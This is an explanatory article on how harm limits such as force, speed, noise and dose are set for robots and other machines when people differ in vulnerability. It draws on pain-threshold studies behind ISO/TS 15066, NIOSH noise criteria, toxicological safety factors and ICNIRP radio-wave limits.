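# Setting harm limits for robots and other physical AI when people differ in vulnerability

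## What a harm limit is and why people differ in what harms them

A harm limit is a number, such as a maximum force, speed, noise level or dose, that a machine or an employer must not exceed. Factories and chemical plants have long worked under such limits. Physical AI systems need them too. These are machines, such as robots, automated cars and insulin pumps, that use software to sense and decide, and that act on bodies or objects. Harm limits are hard to set because the same exposure can injure one person and leave another unhurt.

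Suppose a robot arm bumps three people, moving in the same way and at the same speed each time. It hits a healthy worker on the upper arm, and the worker is only annoyed. A small child is shorter, so the arm hits her head. It hits an 85-year-old woman with brittle bones on the upper arm too, but the blow breaks the bone, or she loses her balance and breaks a hip when she falls.

Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a wheeled mobility robot, weighing 133 kg with its passenger, into two crash dummies, one the size of a child of three to five and one the size of an average American man. At 3.1 metres per second (11 km/h), the readings from the child's chest implied a 51% chance of serious injury. The robot hit the adult on the lower leg, with a 33% chance of breaking the shin. At 1.5 m/s, the child's chest was no longer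 at significant risk, but the adult's shin still had a 15% chance of fracture. People's risks differ partly because their height determines where the machine hits them, and partly because some people's tissue is weaker. The adult figures are for an average man, and according to fracture data cited in the paper, the risk is 1.68 times higher for men over 70 and 1.89 times higher for women over 70.

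### Thresholds and the curve they form

A limit's endpoint is the harm it is meant to prevent, such as the onset of pain, a bruise, a fracture or death. For each endpoint, a person's individual threshold is the lowest exposure at which they suffer that harm.

Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, measured thresholds for the onset of pain in 112 volunteers. To imitate a blow from a robot, they swung a weighted pendulum against a strapped-down body part, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". They estimated the threshold as the midpoint between the last painless blow and the first painful one.

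The readings vary widely, even among healthy adults of working age. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, an earlier report on the same experiments, list 79 readings from such adults for blunt blows to the muscle at the top of the arm. They ranged from 25 newtons (N) to 232 N, with a median of 88 N. (Ten newtons is about the weight of a litre of water.) Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested a narrower group, 40 healthy men in their twenties, and still found considerable differences among them. Even one person's pain threshold changes from one time to another, according to the *Pain threshold map* of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV).

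An invented example shows how such a spread affects a limit. Ten people have pain thresholds on the upper arm of 40, 55, 65, 75, 85, 95, 110, 130, 160 and 220 N. A force of 40 N causes pain in one of them, 100 N in six, and 220 N in all ten. The share of people in pain rises with force, and for a large group the plotted curve is usually S-shaped.

A percentile is a point on that curve. The 75th percentile is the force below which 75% of the thresholds lie. In the group of ten, it falls between the seventh and eighth person, at about 125 N. A blow of that force causes pain in seven of the ten, so a limit set there protects only the other three, though it is easy to misread it as protecting 75% of people. To protect nine, the limit would have to be just below 55 N, and to protect all ten, just below 40 N.

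Toxicologists use the same construction for chemicals. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* assigns each person a threshold dose. The cumulative distribution of those thresholds is the population's dose–response curve, which shows the share of people who would suffer harm if everyone received a given dose.

With enough data a formula can replace the list of people. For body parts where men and women do not clearly differ, Behrens and colleagues use

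share in pain at force F = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln F − β) / α))

where β fixes the middle of the curve and α fixes how far it spreads. For a blunt blow to the forehead they estimate β at 4.50 and α at 0.42. That puts half of people in pain at 90 N and three quarters at 142 N. One person in twenty would feel pain at only 26 N.

The risk of injury at a given speed depends on who is hit. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, used 202 crashes to estimate how the chance of serious or fatal injury rises with the speed of the car. The estimated chance was 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h. Going by the coefficients in their formula, being 40 years older raises the risk about as much as being hit 13 km/h faster. An older analysis by the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety charity, similarly found that a 70-year-old pedestrian struck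 at 25 mph (40 km/h) faces roughly the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old struck at 35 mph (56 km/h).

The *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* on low-dose risk explains that a population's dose-response curve can be smooth even when individuals have sharp thresholds. This matters most at low doses. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* explains that some people in a diverse population may still respond to a dose too low to affect most others. It is therefore hard to promise that nobody will be harmed under any limit much above zero.

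### Facts about bodies, decisions about limits

Variability means real differences between people. Uncertainty means ignorance about the true values. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Uncertainty and Variability*, separates them by what more data can do: data can describe variability better but cannot reduce it, whereas they can reduce uncertainty and sometimes remove it. The agency's example is body weight. Putting everyone in a study on the scales gives a better average than judging by eye, and everyone still weighs what they weighed before. (Usage varies. Some authors, as EPA (2025) acknowledges, treat variability as one kind of uncertainty.)

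The forehead figures contain both. The 20 volunteers who took those blows differed from one another. Because there were only 20 of them, the 75th percentile is also poorly known. The estimate is 142 N, with a 95% confidence interval of 90 to 240 N. Testing 200 volunteers would narrow that interval considerably, but it would not reduce the differences between people.

Even less is known about harms worse than pain, because researchers can't raise the force on a volunteer until a bone breaks. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) notes that most published impact experiments used the bodies of older adults, and that risk estimates from such bodies can have overly wide confidence intervals.

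Uncertainty is a reason to fund another study, or to be cautious until one is done. Variability means that whoever sets the limit has to choose whom to protect, and more research can't settle that choice.

A threshold is a fact about a person's body, however hard to measure, while a limit is a decision and may lie above or below any given person's threshold. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes this decision for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people without a fence between them. Researchers measured pain in 100 people, and the standards then took pressure values from the spread of results. ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for these robots, uses the 75th percentile, though its drafters could have chosen the 10th from the same measurements.

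### Making a limit

Whatever the hazard, the people who set a limit have to choose an endpoint, such as pain or bruising, and that choice can change the limit a lot. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that the force needed to cause bruising or swelling is about three times the force at which pain begins. Han and colleagues recorded two endpoints in the same men, the moment when pressure became painful and the moment when they could bear no more.

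Researchers must then find the exposure that causes the endpoint. For pain, they can test volunteers. For fractures and deaths, they have to rely on dummies, cadavers and records of real crashes, which give only indirect evidence about the living people the limit should protect.

The next step is to allow for variability and uncertainty. The method in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* is to choose the share of people who may suffer the endpoint and solve for the dose. If people's thresholds follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, the dose that harms a chosen share is the median threshold multiplied by exp(zσ). σ measures how much people differ, and z depends on the share: −1.64 for 5% of people, −2.33 for 1%. With a made-up σ of 0.7, the dose that harms 5% is about a third of the median and the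 dose that harms 1% is about a fifth. Where the data come from animals or have other gaps, the method divides the dose again to allow for the uncertainty. Many fields use a fixed safety factor for this.

A harm limit must use a quantity that a machine can measure or control. A robot can't measure a person's pain, so an engineer converts the pain threshold into a force limit and the force limit into a speed limit. In the simplified model that Behrens and colleagues use, the peak force of a blow is roughly the speed multiplied by the square root of mass times tissue stiffness. Halving the permitted force therefore halves the permitted speed, and a machine four times as heavy must move at half the speed to stay within the same force limit.

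In a real arm, the effective mass behind a blow changes with the arm's posture and the direction of impact, as *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) explains, so the speed that a given force limit allows changes as the arm moves. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), the permitted speed also increases linearly with the area that touches the body, so bolting a narrow gripper onto a rounded arm can make a previously acceptable speed too fast.

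### Physical AI among the public

Most robots still work in industry. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots at around 5 million. Most deployed robots still repeat a single task. Others include self-driving taxis in big cities, warehouse robots that sort and move goods, and four-legged machines that inspect oil refineries. Humanoids are still few, but makers shipped about 2,500 in 2024 and one projection for 2026 is around 82,000. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology as humanoids leave controlled industrial settings.

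A factory manager can expect the people working beside the robots to be trained adults of working age. The volunteers who provided the pain data were broadly similar. They were between 16 and 67, and a medical check excluded anyone with an existing condition that might cause complications or skew the results. People on a pavement or in a care home aren't screened this way. Paez-Granados and Billard point out that most crash tests of robots used industrial arms and looked at upper-body injuries in adult operators, whereas a delivery robot may hit a toddler in the chest or a pregnant woman in the belly. Bystanders may also not see the machine coming. A shove that a young, healthy person recovers from may make an older person fall, and in the crash tests a fall onto concrete could cause a serious head injury even when the robot had been moving slowly.

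Automated cars raise the same problem at higher speeds. *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, a study by Schubert, Babisch and colleagues on the website of the robotaxi company Waymo, used German records of 3,112 pedestrians in collisions with passenger vehicles. Children were at higher risk of injury than young adults, and the oldest pedestrians had the highest risk of serious injury. The cars had human drivers, but automated fleets now meet the same kinds of pedestrians every day in dense American cities.

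### Four answers and the questions that divide them

Designers and regulators can respond to these differences in four broad ways. A population limit is one number for everyone, set at a chosen percentile or an accepted level of risk. A worst-case margin is also one number for everyone, but low enough to protect the most vulnerable people the designers expect. A personal limit depends on measurements of the person exposed or facts about them. Tiered limits differ between groups, such as workers and the general public, or between places. All four can leave residual risk, which is the harm still expected when the machine stays within its limit.

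The choice of limit depends on four things. The first is how widely people vary. If the most fragile person's threshold is half the average, one cautious limit for everyone slows the machine only a little, but if it is a twentieth, the same caution may make the machine too slow to be useful. The second is which harm counts. One could argue for a limit at which most people feel slight pain, but nobody would defend one at which most people break a bone. The third is whether the machine can tell who is present. A personal limit doesn't protect a frail stranger whom the robot has classed as a healthy adult. The fourth is who bears the consequences. A slow robot reduces its owner's output, while a fast one leaves the risk with the people who are most easily injured.

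## The case for one limit set at a chosen share of the population

A population limit is the simplest of the four answers because every machine has to meet the same limit, whoever is standing next to it. An inspector can check compliance with an instrument, and nobody has to give a robot their age or medical history. Because the limit comes from a measured curve, the committee that chose it can estimate how many people will be hurt even when every machine complies.

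Collaborative robots offer the clearest example, because some of their limits come straight from tests on volunteers.

### Where the robot contact limits come from

In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, which describes four ways of running a robot close to people. Only one, power and force limiting, allows for physical contact, and it caps how hard that contact may be. In February ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot installations (ISO, 2025). Annex M of that edition contains the same contact limits, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. In the new edition, "collaborative" now describes the whole application, meaning the arm together with its gripper, load and task, rather than the arm alone. A contact limit suits this approach because an installer can measure the force at whatever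 part of the machine would touch a worker.

Each body part has two limits, one for pressure and one for total force. The pressure limit matters most for corners and edges, and the force limit matters most for broad, blunt surfaces. According to Behrens and Pliske, the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, until that product reaches the force limit. Beyond that point, a larger area does not raise the permitted force. For a slow squeeze on the back of the hand, the limits are 190 N per square centimetre and 140 N, so if the pressure were even, the force limit would apply from about three quarters of a square centimetre.

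The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study, *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014), which tested 100 healthy adults between 18 and 66. Of the 100, 57 were men and 40 worked in metalworking firms. A motor pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against 29 points on the body, from the forehead to the calf. At most points the force rose by 5 N every second, and the volunteer pressed a button as soon as the pressure began to hurt. The researchers did this three times at each point. A film of 184 tiny sensors on the plunger showed that the pressure was usually highest at the plunger's corners and edges.

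Muttray and colleagues tabulated the percentiles and left the choice of limit to the ISO committee. The committee's 75th percentile is the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, as Behrens and Pliske confirm. At all 29 points, the pressure limit is the Mainz third quartile rounded to the nearest ten. On the back of the non-dominant hand, for instance, the third quartile was 193 N/cm² and the limit is 190. Half of the volunteers had felt pain there by 141 N/cm², and a tenth by 74.

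The force limits have a weaker basis because they come from older recommendations, which DGUV says were drawn from published literature and random laboratory tests. The Mainz plunger also pressed slowly, whereas a moving robot strikes first and may squeeze afterwards. So the specification allows at least twice as much force or pressure for contacts shorter than half a second, on the grounds that tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one.

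The Magdeburg experiments, which used the pendulum described earlier, were meant to replace these estimates with measurements. Between 2015 and 2019, Behrens, Pliske and their colleagues tested volunteers at 28 of the 29 points. The doctors ruled out the muscle at the side of the neck because nerves that control vital functions run close to it and a volunteer might have fainted. For slow squeezes, the team used a plunger like the one in Mainz, and for blunt contact they fitted a round foam pad three centimetres across. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they couldn't tense their muscles before a blow. The team tested the arms and legs first and moved on to the head only once it was clear that pain began at forces well below those that cause injury.

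The experiments produced about 29,000 readings and no injuries. They also showed that doubling the limit for short blows is only a rough rule. The 75th percentile for a blunt blow was 1.8 times that for a slow squeeze on the back of the hand, but only 1.3 times on the belly. The team used these readings to propose a complete set of limits, keeping the 75th percentile and assuming a workforce that was 70% male.

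### From a share of people to a robot's speed

The S-shaped curve in the previous section gives the share of people in pain at a given force. Solving the same formula for the force gives

F = exp(β) · (q / (1 − q))^α

where q is the share of people the committee is willing to see in pain. For a blunt blow to the back of the hand, the Magdeburg readings give β = 5.25 and α = 0.26. Men and women did not clearly differ at this point, so one pair of values serves for both.

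When q is one half, the bracket equals 1 and the force is exp(5.25), or 191 N. When q is three quarters, the bracket equals 3 and the force is about 252 N. (The rounded values of β and α give a newton or two more.) If the committee wanted only 5% of people to feel pain, the bracket would be 1/19 and the force 89 N. For 1%, they would be 1/99 and 58 N. Near the middle of the curve, the formula agrees well with the raw data, in which the median was 188 N and the third quartile 253 N.

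*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* converts a force into a speed by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass m_R and moves at speed v. The hand has an effective mass m_H and is at rest. The spring, with stiffness k, represents the soft tissue.

As the robot pushes into the hand, the robot slows down and the hand speeds up. The tissue is squeezed hardest at the moment when both move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that common speed is m_R · v / (m_R + m_H). The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision, and the difference is

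½ · (m_R · m_H / (m_R + m_H)) · v²

The spring holds this missing energy. A spring compressed until it pushes back with force F stores F² / 2k. Setting the two amounts equal and solving for the speed gives

v = (F / √k) · √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

ISO/TS 15066 gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N per millimetre. It sets the robot's effective mass at half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of its load, so an arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load counts as 10 kg. With these values, each newton of permitted force allows just under 0.5 cm/s of speed, and 252 N allows 1.22 m/s.

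The formula applies to a hand that is free to recoil. If the hand is trapped against a tabletop, the term 1/m_H drops out and the permitted speed is much lower. The table shows both cases for the same robot.

| Share of people who feel pain | Force on the back of the hand | Speed if the hand can move | Speed if the hand is trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 252 N | 1.22 m/s | 0.29 m/s |
| 50% | 191 N | 0.93 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
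| 5% | 89 N | 0.43 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 1% | 58 N | 0.28 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

The robot's speed falls in proportion to force, so a committee that moved the limit from the 75th percentile to the 5th would cut the speed to about 35% of what it was. Moving the limit to the 1st percentile instead would cut the speed to 23%.

Trapping the hand lowers the permitted speed about as much as moving from the 75th percentile to the 1st. This helps the case for a population limit, because an engineer who lays out the workplace so that the arm can't pin a hand against anything can use a far stricter percentile at about the same speed. Doubling the robot's effective mass to 20 kg would lower the permitted speed by almost 30% with the hand trapped, but by less than 2% with the hand free, because the hand is so light.

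The model is a simplification. Real tissue stiffens as it is compressed, and the specification's formula can overestimate or underestimate the robot's mass, depending on the arm's posture. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* warns that an underestimate may make the calculated speed unsafe. But these errors would affect any limit expressed as a force, including one set for a single person.

### What a single number makes easier

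An engineer can do this calculation at a desk, before the factory has decided who will work beside the robot. The installer can then test the finished machine against the same figures. A temporary worker who arrives later gets the same protection as everyone else, with no need for a medical questionnaire or for the robot to recognise them.

A published limit also gives designers a target. Muttray and colleagues told manufacturers and users that pressure peaks would matter for future limits. At a 2014 meeting of the German standards committee, they learned that some companies had already replaced their angular robot tools with rounded ones. A rounded tool is gentler on everyone it touches, including people more sensitive than anyone in the Mainz sample. Adjusting the robot's speed to each worker would not have given companies the same reason to change the tool.

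A single limit also has an advantage related to the reliability of the measurements. Muttray and colleagues retested 20 of their volunteers about a week later with a different examiner, and another 20 with the same examiner. For force, averaged over all the points on the body, real differences between people accounted for 95% of the variation in the readings with different examiners and 92% with the same one. For peak pressure, the figures were only 82% and 76%, and they were sometimes far lower at single points, such as 19% on the thigh with different examiners.

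Muttray and colleagues concluded that the pressure readings were good enough to set limits for a group but not to assess an individual. Random errors in single readings matter less when a committee needs only the overall distribution, but they could make a personal limit based on the same test badly wrong.

Small samples are another reason to choose a percentile near the middle of the curve. Forty people took the blunt blows to the back of the hand, and the 95% confidence interval for the 75th percentile runs from 206 to 315 N. That range is wide but usable, so a committee choosing this percentile would know roughly what force it was allowing. The 1st percentile is harder to estimate, because a random group of 40 has only about a one-in-three chance of including anyone from the most sensitive 1% of the population. The estimate of 58 N therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the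 curve, and one reading, at 46 N, was lower still.

Equal treatment is another argument for a single limit. In Mainz, women's force thresholds were on average about a quarter lower than men's. Metalworkers tended to have higher thresholds than other people, though the difference was clear at only a few points. Age made little difference. Muttray and colleagues left it to the ISO committee to decide whether the limits should reflect these differences, and the published limits are the same for everyone.

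Separate limits for men and women would have protected women better from pain. They would also have made a robot slower whenever a woman was working next to it, and some managers would have responded by assigning men to that line. With a single limit, an employer gains nothing by choosing tougher workers. This advantage is a reason to have one limit, but it doesn't settle how high the limit should be, because a single limit low enough for most women would also treat everyone alike.

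### Noise at work

Workplace noise limits are an example of a population limit for a permanent harm. Loud noise gradually destroys hearing, and some people lose far more than others from the same exposure. Nobody can reliably predict who will lose more, so setting a limit for each worker was never practical.

In 1998 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency for research on workplace hazards, published *Criteria for a Recommended Standard*, which estimated the damage after a 40-year working life. Many people lose hearing with age anyway, so NIOSH subtracted the share who would have become impaired without noisy jobs. What remained was the excess risk. At an average of 85 decibels over the working day, it was 8%. At 90 decibels, it was 25%. (The decibels here are A-weighted, written dBA, which means adjusted for the ear's sensitivity to different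 pitches.)

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so those five decibels represent about three times as much sound energy. Of 1,000 factory workers who stay for their whole careers, about 80 would have hearing damage from their work under the lower limit and about 250 under the higher one.

NIOSH recommended a limit of 85 dBA. The legal limit in the United States, enforced by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), was 90 dBA and still is. An employer who disagrees with NIOSH has to argue that the extra cost of quieter machines outweighs hearing damage to 170 more people in every thousand, and can't just call 90 dBA safe. These figures can't settle the argument, but they make it hard to avoid. This is what supporters mean when they say that a population limit can be open about its residual risk.

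Other limits are less explicit about how many people may be harmed. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a professional association, publishes widely used limits for chemicals and other workplace hazards. It describes them as conditions under which it believes "nearly all" workers can be exposed day after day without harm to their health. The phrase implies that some workers may be harmed, but a worker can't tell from it whether that means one person in twenty or one in a thousand. NIOSH's 8% sounds worse, but it is more useful to anyone deciding whether to accept the risk.

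Noise rules also show that a single limit can be combined with other protections. OSHA requires employers to offer regular hearing tests to workers whose average exposure is 85 dBA or more. The tests can identify workers who are losing their hearing faster than their colleagues, while the noise limit stays the same for everyone. This works because hearing loss develops over years, which leaves time to act, whereas a single blow from a robot can injure someone without any earlier signs.

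### Who is left out

The usual objection to setting a limit this way is that a percentile makes a moral choice look like a technical one. "The 75th percentile" here means that a committee decided a robot may hurt three quarters of the people on a list, but the phrase sounds like a laboratory result.

That description is accurate, but it also applies to the alternatives. A committee that divides a harmless dose by ten has also decided whom to leave out, and it usually can't say how many people that is. A percentile makes the number explicit, so anyone can dispute it. A trade union can ask for the 25th percentile instead, and both sides can use the formula to see how that would change the robot's speed.

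The share also has to suit the harm. A share of three quarters would be indefensible for hearing loss. For robots, the harm in question is the first trace of pain, which the Magdeburg researchers regard as well short of injury, and the contact is supposed to be rare. Muttray and colleagues describe being caught by a robot as an unwanted event that shouldn't be a normal part of the work and whose cause the employer must investigate.

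Their results show why this condition matters. In 12,047 presses they found 16 small bruises, on ten people, most of them women. All of the bruises appeared after the second or a later press at the same point, so the damage probably builds up. If a robot bumped the same worker in the same place several times a day, the evidence would no longer support the limit.

How open the choice of limit is depends on what people are told. A population limit makes it possible to state the residual risk, but somebody still has to state it. DGUV's short summary of the Mainz project, for example, doesn't name the percentile. A factory worker who read it would learn that the limits came from tests of human pain, but not that most of the volunteers felt pain below those limits.

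A single share can also hide large differences between groups. For a blunt blow to the muscle at the top of the arm, the limit proposed after the Magdeburg experiments is 110 N. According to the fitted curves, a blow of that force would hurt about half of men and nine in ten women. The limit depends on the assumption that 70% of the workers are men. In a factory where most assemblers are women, the robot would move at the same speed and hurt a much larger share of the people around it.

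Supporters of a population limit can answer this objection and keep a single limit. They can publish the share of each group that it protects, or apply the chosen percentile to the more sensitive group. If the committee used the 75th percentile for women alone, the upper-arm limit for everyone would be about 85 N. The robot's permitted speed would fall by roughly a quarter, and women would be at least as well protected as the standard already requires for the workforce as a whole.

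The people missing from the sample are a harder problem. Half of the 100 Mainz volunteers were under 32, and all had passed a medical examination, though DGUV calls the group representative. Muttray and colleagues excluded pregnant women, people with weakened bones, and anyone who took blood thinners or regular painkillers. They also turned away eleven volunteers for conditions such as diabetes, depression or a tendency to bleed, and replaced one woman after she bruised on the first day of testing. People who were afraid of pain mostly did not volunteer.

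There were good reasons for this. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to let researchers press on a volunteer with brittle bones until it hurt. Muttray and colleagues also argue that people who work with robots are probably less anxious about being squeezed than the general public. And ISO restricts the standard to workplaces, so it isn't meant to cover children or care-home residents.

But workplaces employ people with diabetes, pregnant women and people who take blood thinners. The curve was drawn without them, so the figure of 75% who feel pain at the limit doesn't include them. Muttray and colleagues say their results can't simply be applied to people who are ill. A stricter percentile would probably help these workers by slowing the robot down, but nobody could say how much it would help, because even the 1st percentile is calculated only from healthy volunteers.

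Better data could fill some of these gaps. Researchers could study accident records, or test people with milder conditions under medical supervision. Committees could then revise the limit, but they don't always act on new data. In 2019 Behrens and Pliske strongly recommended that future standards use their own pressure limits, most of which were much lower than the Mainz ones, because they doubted that the Mainz figures reflected people's actual pain thresholds. Six years later, the new edition of ISO 10218-2 kept the old limits. Manufacturers and inspectors value a stable limit, which makes a mistaken one slow to correct.

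## The case for a safety margin that covers the most vulnerable

A worst-case margin is designed to protect people not represented in the volunteers' curve, such as workers who are pregnant or on blood thinners, and toddlers on the pavement. Whoever sets the limit takes the exposure at which harm begins, or the highest exposure with no observed harm, and divides it by a safety factor meant to be large enough to protect these people too.

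A safety margin that covers the most vulnerable is easiest to defend when the people at risk never agreed to the exposure. A factory worker is paid to stand beside a robot, gets training, and can complain to a manager or a union. A child on a pavement gains nothing from a passing delivery robot and can't refuse the encounter. Many people also can't leave, such as care-home residents who live where the robot works, just as people can't avoid breathing the air in their own town.

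It is also hard to tell who needs the protection, because brittle bones and the use of blood thinners aren't visible. Jeschke, Alteköster and colleagues similarly note in *Protection of Workers Exposed to Radiofrequency Electromagnetic Fields* (2022) that an employer may not know a worker is pregnant unless she chooses to say so. A limit low enough for her protects her without anyone having to ask whether she is pregnant.

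Finally, the harm that remains under a higher limit is not shared evenly. Suppose a limit would injure one person in a hundred. A person's threshold stays roughly the same from one day to the next, so the same few people would get hurt each time. Their risk would be close to certainty, even though the average risk is 1%.

### The hundredfold factor

Toxicologists have worked with margins of this kind since the 1950s. They can't make people ill to find a chemical's safe dose, so they feed the chemical to animals and look for the highest dose that causes no visible harm. In 1954 two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, Lehman and Fitzhugh, proposed dividing that dose by 100 to get a safe level for humans.

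*Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Martin and Kortenkamp, 2013) traces the history of this number, which was arbitrary from the start. It had to allow for people being more sensitive than rats, sick people being more sensitive than healthy ones, and chemicals in food making each other more harmful. An international committee on food additives accepted it in 1957 "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary".

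By the early 1980s toxicologists had come to treat the safety factor of 100 as 10 for the step from animals to people times 10 for differences between people. That left nothing for mixtures. In 1981 an international panel on pesticides defended the omission by saying that the possible combinations were endless and the data few. It did not argue that the factor was big enough to cover mixtures anyway.

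The toxicologist Andrew Renwick later split each factor of 10 into two smaller factors. One covers toxicokinetics, which is how much of a dose reaches an organ and how long it stays there. The other covers toxicodynamics, which is how strongly the organ reacts to a given amount. Both can differ between people who swallow the same dose, and for these differences Renwick proposed a factor of 4 for toxicokinetics and 2.5 for toxicodynamics.

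The factor of 4 came from studies of six drugs and an artificial sweetener in healthy adults. For five of the seven substances, the standard deviation was at most 80% of the average. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80%, the top 1% of people would have at least about 2.9 times the average level in their bodies. Renwick rounded this up to 4 because the studies were small. In 1994 the International Programme on Chemical Safety set both parts to the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

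None of this showed that 10 was the right total. Renwick chose values that multiplied back to 100 partly so that regulators wouldn't have to reassess every chemical. The split is useful because regulators can replace one part when they have data for it. If tests showed that some people retain six times as much of a substance as the average person, regulators would replace the first 3.2 with 6, and the factor for human differences would rise from 10 to about 19.

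### A reference dose from start to finish

The EPA uses such factors to calculate a reference dose, which is the amount of a chemical that a person, including someone in a sensitive group, could take in every day for life without appreciable risk. The formula is

reference dose = starting dose / (A × H × S × L × D)

A allows for differences between animals and humans, and H allows for differences among humans. S applies when the animals were dosed for only a short part of their lives, L when even the lowest dose tested did some harm, and D when important studies are missing. Each factor is usually 10, 3 or 1, with 1 meaning no allowance is needed.

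Toluene, a solvent in paint and petrol, shows how quickly the factors accumulate. The EPA's 2005 assessment started from a 13-week experiment in which rats' kidneys grew heavier. The agency fitted a curve to the results and cautiously estimated the dose that caused a small, fixed change, which toxicologists call a benchmark dose. The estimate was 238 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Because the agency did not need to start from a dose that had clearly done harm, it set L to 1.

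| Step | Divide by | Dose left (mg/kg per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting dose in rats | – | 238 |
| From rats to people (A) | 10 | 23.8 |
| From typical to sensitive people (H) | 10 | 2.38 |
| From 13 weeks to a lifetime (S) | 10 | 0.238 |
| Missing studies (D) | 3 | 0.079 |

The agency rounded the result to 0.08, which is about 5 mg a day for someone who weighs 60 kg.

The total factor is 3,000, but only a factor of 10 covers differences between people. The other 300 allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive than rats, that 13 weeks was too short, and that the missing studies would have found something new. If none of these turns out to be true, even a person 3,000 times as sensitive as the average would be safe. If all three turn out to be true to the full extent allowed for, only the factor of 10 is left to protect sensitive people.

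An EPA panel advised in 2002 that the total safety margin should not exceed a factor of 3,000, because if a chemical seems to need a larger one, too little is known about it to set a reference dose.

### Radio waves

The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) publishes exposure limits for radio waves, including those from phones and phone masts. Its *Guidelines for Limiting Exposure to Electromagnetic Fields (100 kHz to 300 GHz)* (2020) set out each step from identifying the harm to setting the limit.

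Radio waves warm the body, and ICNIRP mainly aims to limit that warming. Some scientists dispute its view that no other harm has been established at low levels. For the whole body, ICNIRP chose to keep the rise in core temperature below 1°C. Workers have more accidents when they are hotter, and a core temperature above 40°C can lead to fatal heat stroke. The radio-wave studies showed no clear threshold, so ICNIRP took the 1°C figure from ACGIH's guidance on heat at work.

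According to models and experiments, an adult resting naked in a room at 28°C would have to absorb radio energy at about 6 watts per kilogram of body weight (W/kg) for at least an hour to produce that rise. ICNIRP used 4 W/kg instead because there were few measurements. For comparison, a resting adult's own metabolism produces about 1 W/kg, and a runner's about 12.

ICNIRP then applied safety factors, which it calls reduction factors. It divided 4 W/kg by 10 for workers, giving 0.4 W/kg, and by 50 for the public, giving 0.08 W/kg.

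The reason for the extra factor of five is close to the argument about consent. ICNIRP defines exposed workers as adults trained to recognise the risk and able to do something about it. The public includes people of every age and state of health, who may not know they are exposed and may have no control over it. Frailty is only part of the reason, and the people usually considered more vulnerable are not always more vulnerable to this hazard. Children, for example, need to absorb more power per kilogram than adults before their core temperature rises by 1°C, because they lose heat more efficiently.

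Limits for parts of the body follow the same steps with smaller factors. These figures apply up to 6 gigahertz:

| Part of the body | Level treated as harmful (W/kg) | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 4 | 0.4 (divided by 10) | 0.08 (divided by 50) |
| Head and torso | 20 | 10 (divided by 2) | 2 (divided by 10) |
| Limbs | 40 | 20 (divided by 2) | 4 (divided by 10) |

At 20 W/kg in the head or torso, the brain and other deep tissue might warm by 2°C, or skin and muscle by 5°C. ICNIRP divides this level by a smaller safety factor than it uses for whole-body heating because local warming depends less on the weather and on how well a person sweats, both of which vary widely, and because the resulting injury is less serious than heat stroke.

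ICNIRP now applies the public's limits to pregnant workers, which its 1998 guidelines did not. It says it has no evidence that exposure at the workers' limit harms a fetus. But it counts the fetus as a member of the public, and based on modeling, a fetus could absorb more than the public limit while its mother stays within the workers' limit.

ICNIRP lists several reasons for its reduction factors, including biological differences such as age and sex, tissue temperature before exposure, conditions such as humidity and clothing, errors in calculating the absorbed power, gaps in the health research, and general caution. It doesn't give each reason a separate share, so nobody can say how much of the factor of 50 is there for an 80-year-old with a weak heart, or how much could be removed if research closed one of the gaps. ICNIRP says that uncertainty about whole-body exposure has shrunk enough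 since 1998 to justify smaller factors, but it kept the old ones because it valued stable limits more than a small correction.

### Hot rooms and small workers

Jeschke and colleagues, most of whom work for European occupational safety and public health institutes, accept ICNIRP's general approach but doubt that the workers' margins cover real workplaces. The permitted temperature rises are based on a person at rest in a comfortable room. A worker in thick clothing who lifts heavy loads in a hot, humid hall is already warmer before any exposure. Very few studies have combined radio waves with heat, clothing and exercise. ICNIRP suggests that such workers monitor their core temperature, but this is impractical in day-to-day work.

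They are less worried about the whole-body limit, where a factor of 10 makes dangerous overheating unlikely even in a warm room. The factor of 2 for the limbs leaves a much smaller margin. It allows an arm to stay 2.5°C warmer than normal for as long as the exposure lasts, and there have been few experiments on whole limbs. This matters for people who operate machines that weld plastic with radio waves, because their hands and forearms are close to the electrodes. People can't rely on pain to warn them when deep muscle or bone overheats.

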